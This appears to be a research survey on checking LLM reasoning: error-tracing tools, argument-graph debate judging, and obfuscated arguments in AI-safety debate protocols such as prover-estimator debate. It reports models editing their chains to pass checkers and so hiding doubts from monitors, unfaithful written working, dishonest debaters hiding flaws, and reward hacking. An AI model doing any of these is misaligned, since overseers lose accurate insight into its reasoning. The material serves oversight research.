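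They tested the automatic checks on 13 long traces with 1,171 checkable sentences. On average, the tool found 80% of the errors in a trace, while GPT-5 with a simple prompt found 66%. But only 31% of the sentences the tool flagged were wrong, compared with 43% for GPT-5. About 44% of the tool's false alarms were sentences flagged for supposedly inheriting an earlier error. In one trace, the web search found a claim similar but not equivalent to a true statement about sums of consecutive integers. The tool treated the claim as a refutation and therefore flagged a run of 18 steps. Tracing errors through the links thus also spreads the checker's own mistakes, although a user who follows the links back can dismiss many of the resulting false alarms together.

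Sixteen people tried the tool and gave it 6.25 out of 7 for locating wrong steps. Chen and colleagues conclude that it helps more than reading plain text, but they had nobody do the tasks with plain text and don't report how many errors participants found. The ratings suggest that people liked the tool, but the study doesn't show that it helped them find errors better than plain text would have.

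A controlled experiment by Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, provides better evidence. They randomly assigned 125 students to different displays of solutions to school mathematics problems. Students who saw a graph of the steps located the wrong step 85.2% of the time, compared with 66.1% for those who saw plain text. The graph group was also better at judging whether a solution was right (85.6% against 73.5%), but this result is less informative than the one for locating errors, because nine of every ten solutions contained an error and a student who rejected them all would have scored 90%.

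The graph display also had the advantage of coloured numbers, a summary of the problem and buttons for moving through the steps. A text display with similar extras reached 79.3% for locating errors, so the links themselves may have added only a few points. The solutions had just four to seven steps, with errors inserted on purpose, and Lim and colleagues' readers did very well with plain steps on solutions of similar length. It is therefore unclear whether links help people with the long traces that ReasonDiag is meant for, especially when many of the red marks are wrong.

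### When a chain passes but the model took another route

Feng and colleagues also showed VeriCoT's error reports to the model and had it revise the chains that failed. The share of chains that passed rose from 45.2% to 60.1% on ProofWriter, from 25.3% to 33.4% on BioASQ and from 15.2% to 25.2% on SARA. The share of correct answers changed by less than two percentage points on each dataset. In the tax example, the chain passed after the model deleted the remark about jurisdiction.

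The revised chains are easier to verify, which helps someone deciding whether to accept a conclusion. But they are a worse record of how the model reached its answer, because it wrote them after it had produced that answer and received the checker's objections. Removing a doubt from a chain may leave the argument intact but hide something that a person monitoring the model would have wanted to see.

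Even a chain that passes without revision can be misleading about how the model reached its answer. Every checker described here would approve the skip-step ticket model's written working because it is correct, even though the model never uses that working to reach its answer.

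## Judging a debate when the support and attack links are not marked

A debate judge has to work out which arguments answer which, usually from a transcript that doesn't mark the links. If one side makes five points and the other replies to three of them, the judge needs to know which three, and whether anyone defended them afterwards. In *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can do this. They took debates for which people had drawn argument graphs, removed the links, and asked models to rank the arguments from strongest to weakest.

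### A rule for scoring arguments

For a reference ranking, they turned each graph into scores with a rule called QuAD (Quantitative Argumentation Debate). Every argument starts with the same weight, $\theta = 0.5$. The rule then adjusts it using the scores $\sigma$ of the arguments that attack or support it directly:

$$v_a = \theta\prod_{\text{attackers } b}(1-\sigma_b) \qquad v_s = 1-(1-\theta)\prod_{\text{supporters } c}(1-\sigma_c)$$

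An argument with only attackers scores $v_a$, and one with only supporters scores $v_s$. If it has both, it scores the average of $v_a$ and $v_s$, and if it has neither, it stays at 0.5. For example, one supporter with a score of 0.5 raises an argument to 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, and one attacker with the same score lowers it to 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. With both, its score is the average, 0.5.

Sanayei and colleagues work through a debate about random breath tests for drivers:

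| | Argument | Supporters | Attackers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Random tests deter drunk driving. | 2, 5, 7 | 3 | 0.492 |
| 2 | A review found that the perceived risk of detection matters. | none | none | 0.5 |
| 3 | Countries with random tests have seen no real fall in drink driving. | 4 | none | 0.75 |
| 4 | A survey in Maryland found no deterrent effect. | none | none | 0.5 |
| 5 | Checkpoints reduced alcohol-related crashes by 20%. | none | 6 | 0.25 |
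| 6 | Repeat offenders are unlikely to respond. | none | none | 0.5 |
| 7 | Random tests work better than the alternatives. | none | 8 | 0.25 |
| 8 | Most drivers who get caught are not caught by random tests. | none | none | 0.5 |

For argument 1, $v_a$ is 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125 and $v_s$ is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.859. Their average is 0.492. Arguments 5 and 7 raise this average only a little because each has an unanswered attacker.

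QuAD scores do not depend on what the arguments say. A false claim that nobody answers keeps its score of 0.5, while a well-sourced statistic drops to 0.25 after one weak rebuttal. Sanayei and colleagues chose QuAD partly because earlier research found that its principles match how people judge the strength of arguments. But the reference scores for these debates still come from a formula, so a model that disagrees with them may be more accurate about which arguments are true.

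The rule also treats all supporters as independent. In the museum example, the ticket price and the head count support the £60 total only together. If an opponent reduced the head count's score to zero, QuAD would still give the total 0.75, although the total would no longer follow. The averaging step also means that even an attacker with a score of zero can lower an argument's score. If an argument has 0.75 from one supporter, adding such an attacker lowers it to 0.625. A later version of the rule, DF-QuAD, removes this drop.

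### Ranking the arguments from the text

The test debates contained 325 arguments and 303 links. Of the arguments, 83 came from the three acts of *Twelve Angry Men*, a play about a jury. The rest came from 19 debates on DebatePedia, a website where users contribute points for and against a proposal. People wrote all of it, but none of it is a transcript of real opponents trying to persuade a judge.

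Four models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet, Command R+ and Llama 3 70B) received each debate as a numbered list in its original order. The prompt included an instruction to consider logical strength and the connections between arguments, but it didn't explain QuAD. Some versions added worked examples or an instruction to list the links before ranking. The table gives average rank correlations between the models' rankings and the QuAD ranking, along with F1 scores for the links.

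| Prompt | Ranking, DebatePedia | Ranking, *Twelve Angry Men* | Links, DebatePedia | Links, *Twelve Angry Men* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.11 | 0.11 | n/a | n/a |
| Three examples, rankings only | 0.29 | 0.24 | n/a | n/a |
| List the links, no examples | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| List the links, one example | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| List the links, three examples | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.71 | 0.56 |

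With the plain prompt, the models' rankings were almost uncorrelated with the reference. The best prompt produced a moderate correlation, but it was weaker on longer debates. In the play, the correlation was 0.43 for the third act, which has 11 arguments, but 0.33 and 0.28 for the first two, which have 39 and 33.

Ties make a perfect score impossible on some debates. Half of the breath-test arguments score exactly 0.5, so their order is arbitrary, but the models still had to order them. With the usual treatment of ties, the best possible ranking of that debate would have a correlation of about 0.93. Ties therefore explain only a small part of the gap.

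### Finding the links without using them

Sanayei and colleagues observe that the prompts that recovered the links best also produced the best rankings, but their table gives little support for this beyond the prompt with three examples on DebatePedia. Including one example in the prompt raised the link score by 0.23 on both sets of debates and left the rankings almost unchanged. In the play's third act, the link score rose from 0.33 to 0.71 while the correlation stayed at 0.43.

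The models may have listed the links and then ranked the arguments some other way. Or they may have used the links but combined them differently from QuAD, whose arithmetic they had never seen. Changing one link in a model's list and having the model rank the arguments again would help distinguish these explanations. The three examples also showed the models what sort of ranking the researchers wanted, which could have improved the rankings without improving their understanding of the debate.

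The link scores may also overstate the models' ability. On DebatePedia, GPT-4o found 75% of the real links without an example and 74% with one, but the share of its proposed links that were real rose from 36% to 74%. In these graphs, each argument supports or attacks at most one other, and GPT-4o may have learned that convention from the single example. Many links also point to the main claim. In the breath-test debate, a rule that connects every argument to argument 1 would find four of the seven linked pairs without using the text, although it wouldn't identify which were support and which were attack.

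### Changing the order

Shuffling the arguments in a debate doesn't change its graph or QuAD scores, so a judge who tracked the links perfectly would still rank the arguments the same way. Sanayei and colleagues put each debate into five new orders and tested Llama 3 70B. When the model was given three examples that listed the links, shuffling lowered its correlation with the QuAD rankings from 0.45 to 0.34 on DebatePedia and from 0.35 to 0.17 on the play. They conclude that models rely more on the flow of a conversation than on its structure.

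But the order of a conversation is good evidence of its structure. Replies tend to come soon after what they answer, and words such as "that" refer back to it, so a human judge would probably do worse on a shuffled jury scene too. The new orders may also have been less natural than random ones. Sanayei and colleagues used topological sorting, which by the standard definition would place each argument before the one it supports or attacks. If they followed that definition, the models received every rebuttal before the claim it rebuts.

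With the plain prompt, the correlation varied with argument length. It was 0.42 among the shortest quarter of arguments in a DebatePedia debate, 0.11 among the next-to-longest quarter and 0.24 among the longest. With three examples that listed the links, it was between 0.63 and 0.69 in every quarter. These figures are noisy because a quarter of a typical debate is only about three arguments.

Newer models might do much better. Among the Llama models, the largest tested, with 405 billion parameters, did best. Training for step-by-step reasoning did not guarantee better results. DeepSeek-R1 only matched the stronger general models on the play and did worse than all four on DebatePedia, where it often broke the required format.

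### Judging one attack at a time

Ranking all the arguments in a debate at once may be a bad task to give a model. *GRASP* (Misra, Orvieto and colleagues, 2026) had six newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5, judge 300 debates written by other models, each with 20 or 40 arguments. When the judges ranked the arguments directly, two judges typically disagreed about the order of a third of all pairs of arguments (a Kendall's tau of 0.31 to 0.34).

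GRASP gives the judge a narrower question. For each ordered pair, it scores from 0 to 1 how strongly the first argument attacks the second. A formula then combines the scores:

$$\text{score}=\frac{1+\beta\times\text{defence}}{1+\alpha\times\text{attack}}$$

An argument's attack total is the sum of its attackers' scores, each multiplied by the strength of its attack. Its defence total is the sum of the scores of the arguments that attack those attackers, each multiplied by the strengths of both attacks in the chain. A program recalculates the scores until they settle. With this method, two judges disagreed about only 19% of pairs (a tau of about 0.62). Explaining to the judges what kind of strength to look for was less effective. It slightly raised agreement between their direct rankings when the arguments had been written independently, but cut it to 0.06 in turn-by-turn debates.

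Higher agreement between judges doesn't mean the results are more accurate. For a 20-argument debate, GRASP combines 380 judgements, one for each ordered pair, while a direct ranking uses only one, so much of the random variation in GRASP's results should cancel out. A fairer comparison would also combine many direct judgements from each judge.

One debatable consequence of the formula is that an attacked argument can score higher than an unattacked one. Suppose B attacks A, C attacks B, and both attacks have full strength. With the paper's settings ($\alpha=1$, $\beta=0.6$), C scores 1, B scores 0.5 and A scores 1.6 ÷ 1.5 = 1.07, whereas A would score 1 if nobody had attacked it. In practice, though, the arguments that receive the least total attack mostly rank highest (the correlation between rank and incoming attack is −0.96).

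This can give irrelevant arguments a high rank. In a debate about giving young people's votes more weight, one argument says that blockchain voting platforms could handle unequal votes securely. GRASP ranked it first for four of the six judges and second or third for the others, whereas the judges' direct rankings put it between 17th and 39th out of 40. GRASP probably ranked it so high because few of the other arguments had any reason to dispute a technical aside, and the average attack on it was only 0.17. Misra and colleagues instead present such cases as evidence that GRASP finds structurally important arguments.

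Misra and colleagues also tested the attack scores on 152 pairs of points and counterpoints written by people for a debating website. A point's own counterpoint received a higher attack score than another argument from the same page about 83% of the time. It had the highest score for only 23% of points, and one of the five highest for 67%. Some of the other arguments may also have been good objections, so the 23% probably understates the scores' accuracy. Models can therefore recognise attacks fairly well, but readers can't assume that the strongest link in a model's graph is the real reply.

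GRASP's scores also failed to predict which side human voters found more convincing, with an accuracy of 49%. Misra and colleagues expected this because they define strength by how well an argument withstands attack, not by its appeal. But the test used attack scores from an older, smaller language model, so it is weak evidence about graphs built by the newer judges.

Models can match human ratings of persuasiveness without tracking any replies. In *Debatable Intelligence* (2025), Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues had 23 models rate 631 opening speeches, each already rated by 15 people. The best models agreed with individual raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other. But an opening speech has no opposing speech to answer, so this result is no reason to trust the same models to judge a full debate.

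### Extracting and storing the links

Graph-based judging requires first finding the links between statements, and support links are easier to find than attack links. In *From Argument Components to Graphs*, Baba and Chudziak (2026) had Gemini 2.5 models label pairs of statements from student essays as support, attack or neither. Their best method had an F1 of 0.630 for support and 0.427 for attack, though the test included only 42 attacks.

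They also had models debate the labels. Debating all 2,407 pairs corrected 249 labels but made 236 correct ones wrong. Debating only the 14% of pairs where the first model had the lowest confidence corrected 84 labels and made 48 wrong. The first model's high-confidence labels were usually right, but a debater assigned to the other label could still invent a plausible case that misled the judge.

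*HEDGE* (Abaskohi, Mostajabdaveh and Zhou, 2026) stores links between claims during the debate. The system splits the speeches into short claims, groups related ones, and has GPT-4o-mini connect them with five kinds of link: supports, refutes, evidence for, depends on and leads to. Debaters can then retrieve a few relevant claims and their links instead of rereading the transcript. With GPT-4o-mini as the debaters, HEDGE was on average 5.0 percentage points more accurate across seven benchmarks than the best competing multi-agent system.

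The improvement doesn't show that the links are right, because HEDGE also chooses which claims to keep and groups them by topic. When Abaskohi and colleagues used other models to label the links, accuracy changed by at most 0.5 points. Either the models label links about equally well or the debaters don't depend much on the links. Scrambling the links would be a good way to find out. The paper's example labels the claim that a film stars Shirley Temple as a character "evidence for" the claim that she portrayed that character in the film. The second claim restates the first, so the link adds no independent support.

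### Whether the judge should have a graph

*Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (2026) directly compares judges with and without a graph. A model that read the text of the debates was correct 73.9% of the time, and one that received a graph was correct 75.1% of the time. The second judge also received scores for the individual arguments and an initial estimate of the answer, so the graph may have contributed very little. Replacing the judge with a formula based on DF-QuAD raised accuracy to 78.4%.

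This suggests that models have more trouble combining links than reading them, which fits the third act of *Twelve Angry Men*. But when the initial estimate was already confident, the formula introduced more errors (33) than it corrected (25).

A formula also makes the result depend heavily on each link. If a model missed the attack on argument 1 in the breath-test debate, that argument's score would rise from 0.492 to 0.859, moving it from sixth place to first. Attacks were the hardest links for Baba and Chudziak's models to label, and a judge who saw only the finished scores could not tell that one was missing.

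So someone has to check the graph, and models are not ideal for even the simplest checks. In *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, Bąba and Chudziak (2026) planted faults such as circular support and links to missing claims in 112 small graphs drawn by people. Gemini 3.7 Flash caught nearly all the faults, but it wrongly flagged 11 of the 112 correct graphs and sometimes changed its verdict when given the same graph again. An ordinary program made no such mistakes and took about a millisecond. Bąba and Chudziak propose using programs for whatever can be checked exactly, models for the rest, debate only where the models are unsure, and people for anything still unresolved.

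However, no program can tell whether one argument really attacks another, and mistakes about this would do the most damage here. The debaters could help catch them, because the side that made an attack has a reason to complain if the graph leaves it out, and the other side has a reason to challenge one that the graph wrongly includes. The judge would then need to examine only the disputed links, with the relevant passages beside them. For now, it seems reasonable to give judges a graph as an index to the transcript, but not to let its scores decide the winner. Even a correct graph would be of limited use against obfuscated arguments, which are long cases that contain a flaw the opponent cannot locate.

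## Debate arguments too long to check link by link

A judge with a correct graph of a debate still has to determine whether the claims in it are true, and a long argument may contain more than she has time to check. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a way around this in *AI Safety via Debate*, the paper that introduced debate as a way to train and supervise models. In the recursive version of debate, one debater breaks its claim into sub-claims and the opponent picks the one it thinks is false. The first debater then breaks that one down, and they continue until they reach a claim simple enough for the judge to decide.

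*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) gives an example from software. One model writes a large change to a program, and the other says that a particular function returns the wrong value. After a few exchanges, they disagree only about which version of a library is installed, and the judge can look that up without reading the rest of the code.

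Debate can greatly reduce how much the judge has to check. If every claim has ten sub-claims and the debate goes three levels deep, the full argument has 1,000 claims at the bottom, and the judge checks one. But the opponent has to lead her to the right one. The 2018 proofs assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, which could always find the false sub-claim, but real models can't always find it.

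### A flaw that neither debater can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports on experiments at OpenAI in which people debated physics problems in front of human judges. Dishonest debaters could evade questions, or use an ambiguous word and decide later what it had meant. New rules dealt with these tactics, but Barnes and Christiano found no rule that dealt with *obfuscated arguments*, which have many steps, a few of them false. Both debaters know that the conclusion of such an argument is wrong, but neither knows which steps are false.

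Such arguments are surprisingly easy to construct. Suppose both debaters know that a museum lost money last year, but neither knows how many tickets it sold. The dishonest one says that the museum made a profit, and offers two claims:

1. The museum sold more than 40,000 tickets.
2. If it sold more than 40,000 tickets, it made a profit.

In formal logic, an "if" statement is false only when its first half is true and its second half is false. So exactly one of these claims is false. It is the second claim if the museum sold more than 40,000 tickets, and the first if it didn't. If the sales figure is equally likely to be above or below 40,000, the honest debater can say only that each claim has a 50% chance of being false.

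Barnes and Christiano show that the dishonest debater can split each claim again in the same way, using another statement whose truth nobody knows. This gives four claims, one of them false. After seven rounds of splitting, there are 128 claims and still only one is false, so each is 99.2% likely to be true.

Barnes and Christiano did much the same in ordinary language for all the physics questions they were studying, including one about icebergs and one about a ball on a string. The dishonest debater repeatedly picks a sub-claim that is probably true if its answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if its answer is wrong. It either ends up defending something true or collects enough false assumptions to support a false answer. They did not systematically test whether other experts could find the flaws, so it is unclear how well hidden the flaws were.

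### Why an honest argument can look the same

Suppose an argument has 100 steps, all of them necessary, and one is false. A judge who checks ten steps at random has a 10% chance of finding it. If she initially thought the argument was equally likely to be sound or to have a single flaw, finding ten correct steps would lower the chance of a flaw only from 50% to 47%. She would have to check 95 steps to get it below 5%.

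The judge can't reject every argument that might contain a hidden flaw, because honest arguments might contain one too. If each of 100 steps has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that all of them are right is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. An honest debater who is 99% sure of every step therefore can't promise that the whole argument is sound. The dishonest debater can say that the honest argument has a mistake somewhere, just as the honest debater says of the obfuscated argument.

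Barnes and Christiano also drew honest arguments for some of their physics questions. Each had about 30 claims with less than half of the argument written out. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on a single claim at the bottom. They thought this was probably too high a requirement.

Barnes and Christiano's simplest example is about RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. The honest debater uses a fast test to show that the number isn't prime. The dishonest one says that it has no prime factors below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but can't reliably say which without being able to factor the number, and no publicly known method can do that in a reasonable time. They don't think this trick would defeat debate, because the honest debater could explain that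 checking a proof of the test is much easier than finding factors. They could not find such a clear difference in the physics arguments.

The logical links in a debater's argument may differ from the causal links that led to its belief. This mismatch is poor evidence that the argument is obfuscated or the debater dishonest, because an honest expert's argument may show it too. She may reach her conclusion through intuition built up over hundreds of similar problems, and then have to write a long explicit argument for a judge who lacks that intuition.

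### Why marking the links does not solve it

The argument trees in these experiments already had their links marked. Each claim came with the sub-claims that were supposed to imply it, and another of the new rules let a debater dispute whether they did. In the museum example, the links are valid because the profit would follow if both claims were true, but the content of one claim is mistaken.

Checking an argument premise by premise makes each step easier to judge, but it doesn't reduce the number of steps to check. A judge given a graph of a 100-step proof would see that every step is necessary, so she could not safely skip any.

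Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if it is short enough for random checks to find a flaw, or robust enough to still hold despite several flaws. A judge who can check every step hardly needs a debate, because both sides could write out their whole case for a checker to read.

A 2024 post, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, explores a way to catch a debater that claims to know more than it does. The opponent secretly multiplies two primes, gives the product to a fresh copy of the debater, and asks about its factors. If the copy says there are none, the opponent reveals the two primes. This works only if the opponent can make up a similar problem with a known answer, and the post gives a cryptographic example in which that is infeasible.

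### How prover-estimator debate works

Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead change who has to find the flaw. One model, the *prover*, argues for an answer, and the other, the *estimator*, only gives probabilities. The prover scores points by showing that those probabilities are wrong. If neither model can find a flaw, the prover gains very little from hiding it.

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes.
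2. The prover says whether that probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into sub-claims.
3. The estimator gives a probability for each sub-claim, which can depend on whether the earlier ones are true.
4. A program uses these probabilities to mark each sub-claim true or false at random, and works out what the results imply about the main claim. The prover gains points if they differ from the estimator's first probability in the direction it predicted, and loses points if they differ in the other direction.
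5. The prover picks one sub-claim, and the next round starts from the estimator's probability for it.
6. In the last round, the judge decides whether the remaining claim is true, and her verdict replaces the program's result.

Later rounds are worth more points, so a prover that loses points early can recover them.

Step 4 penalizes an estimator for giving inconsistent probabilities. Suppose the estimator gives a true claim a probability of 20%. The prover says that this is too low and offers three independent pieces of evidence, any two of which would establish the claim. If the estimator gives each piece 90%, those probabilities imply that the claim is about 97% likely, and the prover gains 77% of the points at stake on average.

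Suppose a dishonest prover offers four sub-claims, all of them necessary, and neither model can identify the false one. The estimator gives the main claim a 0% chance of being true and assumes that exactly one sub-claim is false, with each equally likely to be the one. Each sub-claim then has a 75% chance of being true, but the program never marks all four true, so these probabilities are consistent with 0% for the main claim. Whichever sub-claim the prover picks will be true about three times in four, matching the estimate. The prover can't predict which way the estimator is wrong, so it gains nothing on average.

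### Which arguments are stable enough

A dishonest estimator can use the same defence against an honest prover. Given a correct proof with 100 necessary steps, it can claim that exactly one step is false and give each a 99% probability of being true. The estimator is then completely wrong about the conclusion but only one percentage point off on each step, so checking any single step gives the prover almost no evidence against it.

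The protocol therefore works for an honest prover only if the prover's argument is *stable*, meaning that small errors about the sub-claims can't add up to a large error about the main claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have corrected an error in their original theorem and revised this definition. Now, if every sub-claim's probability is off by at most $\varepsilon$, the main claim's probability can be off by at most $\rho\varepsilon$. A smaller $\rho$ means a more stable argument.

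*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a claim that counts as true if most published papers on the subject are correct and support it. The table compares a long proof with two versions of this example.

| Argument | False sub-claims needed to overturn it | $\rho$ | Possible effect of a one-point error in every sub-claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 papers support the claim | 17 | about 4 | about 4 points |
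| 50 of 99 papers support the claim | 1 | 50 | 50 points |
| A proof needs all 100 of its steps | 1 | 100 | 100 points |

The first argument is fairly stable and the other two are not. This is similar to the difference between convergent and linked premises.

Arranging the proof in smaller groups doesn't make it stable. If every claim depends on two others, $\rho$ is only 2 at each level, but these factors multiply across levels. After seven levels the error factor is $2^7 = 128$, the same as the number of claims at the bottom.

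Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that a prover can make an unstable argument stable by supporting each claim with enough independent evidence and taking a majority vote. But the protocol doesn't check that the evidence is independent. If most of the 66 papers relied on the same faulty dataset, they could support the same wrong conclusion, and the vote would make it look well established.

### What the theorems prove

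Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two main results. The first is that an honest prover can secure a minimum average score against any estimator if its argument is stable and it can answer every sub-claim correctly. An estimator that denies a true claim must eventually contradict itself or disagree with the judge, and the prover then wins enough points to make up for its earlier losses.

The second result is that for any prover, some estimator can keep the prover's average score close to the score warranted by its share of correct answers. This holds even if the prover's arguments are unstable or obfuscated. So although an unstable argument can make an honest prover lose the debate, it doesn't let a prover raise its average score by lying.

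The estimator in the second result needs only moderately more computation than the prover, although the amount grows exponentially with the number of sub-claims per round. The bigger problem is that the proof constructs this estimator through a training process that uses the true answers, which nobody would have in practice. The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but not that ordinary training would produce one. The guarantee also covers only average performance over many questions, so the prover could still gain by lying on some of them.

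Li and colleagues remove this last weakness with a simpler protocol. The first debater loses if the second can show that the argument is too sensitive to errors. Otherwise the second debater picks a sub-claim at random, with probabilities based on the argument's structure, so it doesn't need to know which sub-claims are false. If the claim about the 66 papers is wrong, at least 17 of them must be false support, so a random pick finds one at least 26% of the time.

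With three levels of such votes, a single debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a lie, and about 190 debates would give a 95% chance of catching it. The full argument would have 970,299 claims at its lowest level. The guarantee applies to every question, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does.

Li and colleagues also prove a limit that applies to any protocol that learns about human judgement only by asking the judge questions. For an argument that needs all 100 of its steps, such a protocol must check at least 90 of them to be right 95% of the time. So better rules alone won't make it possible to verify long, fragile arguments with only a few checks. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving mathematical claims to proof-checking software and using debate for claims that rest on noisy evidence. This seems sensible, but it doesn't help with a long legal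 or strategic argument that software can't check and that fails if any one step is wrong.

### Barnes's objection

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) summarised the protocol on the AI Alignment Forum in *Prover-Estimator Debate*. In response, Beth Barnes, who had helped to identify the problem of obfuscated arguments in 2020, praised the technical work but argued that it should not much change anyone's view of whether such arguments are a problem for methods that break claims into parts.

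Irving agreed and said he hoped for more experiments with people and for datasets designed to detect obfuscated arguments. Jacob Pfau asked her to explain. He thought most people who knew about the problem should see it as significant progress if obfuscation now threatened only honest provers with unstable arguments.

Barnes replied that she had always thought the difficulty was recognising good arguments. A protocol can avoid endorsing lies by rejecting everything that might be obfuscated, but it then rejects many honest arguments too. She also didn't think the new protocol solved the examples in the original report.

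She seems right about what a judge can learn. In 2020 she could not tell an honest 100-step argument from an obfuscated one, and under the new protocol the honest one can still lose. But Pfau has a point about training, because a protocol that keeps debaters from gaining by lying is useful even if it leaves some true answers unproved.

Barnes described two ways the problem might still be manageable. First, it may rarely arise, either because obfuscated arguments are hard to construct on most subjects or because honest debaters can usually find a short, stable argument. She acknowledged that the honest debaters in her experiments might have done better with more independent lines of evidence. Second, a protocol might be able to show whether the debaters would know where to look for a flaw if there were one. A judge could then trust some long arguments that are unstable but that the debaters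 understand well.

### What experiments have tested

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters to play prover-estimator debate on questions about long passages of text. Larger models took the place of the human judge. Training barely worked. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60%, and its prover's average reward remained mostly negative. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the sub-claims drifted away from the original claim and the estimator's probabilities stayed near 50%.

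Guan and Hou conclude that the protocol's incentives don't suit this kind of training, and that small models alone don't explain the failure. Their experiment is too limited to show this. They updated the prover only once every five training rounds, so the smallest prover received at most about 20 updates and unsurprisingly hardly changed. They also kept the debates shallow and did not measure obfuscation, so the experiment barely tests whether the protocol prevents it.

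Other recent experiments are more encouraging about debate in general. In August 2026, Google DeepMind reported in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that debate could reduce a common problem in training models on another model's verdicts. When one model trained alone on mathematics problems, the judge's scores kept rising while the model's true accuracy peaked and then fell, but with debate both rose. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, found that weaker models judged code, logic and mathematics better with debate than with a single adviser, but only if they were capable enough to begin with.

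These studies are weak evidence about long arguments, because debate can improve judgements on average even if none of the debates contains a well-hidden flaw. Many test debates are also short. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), for example, uses 200 debates with three turns per debater. Irving said in 2025 that experiments since the original report had been too weak to detect the problem, and Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) listed it as unsolved. No experiment since then seems to have measured how often obfuscated arguments arise in debates between real models.

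Pfau has suggested a test of how often honest debaters can find stable arguments. The debaters can see a textbook's proof of a theorem, but the judge can't, and they argue about whether the proof uses a second theorem. A dishonest debater could offer a different proof that is also correct, so the honest one would need other evidence about which proof the book is likely to use.

Researchers could also run the test that Barnes and Christiano left undone. One model would build false arguments using their method, and an equally capable model would look for the flaws. If the second model usually found them, obfuscated arguments might be a smaller problem in practice than in theory. If it didn't, researchers could give it honest arguments of the same length and check whether it rated them less likely to be flawed.
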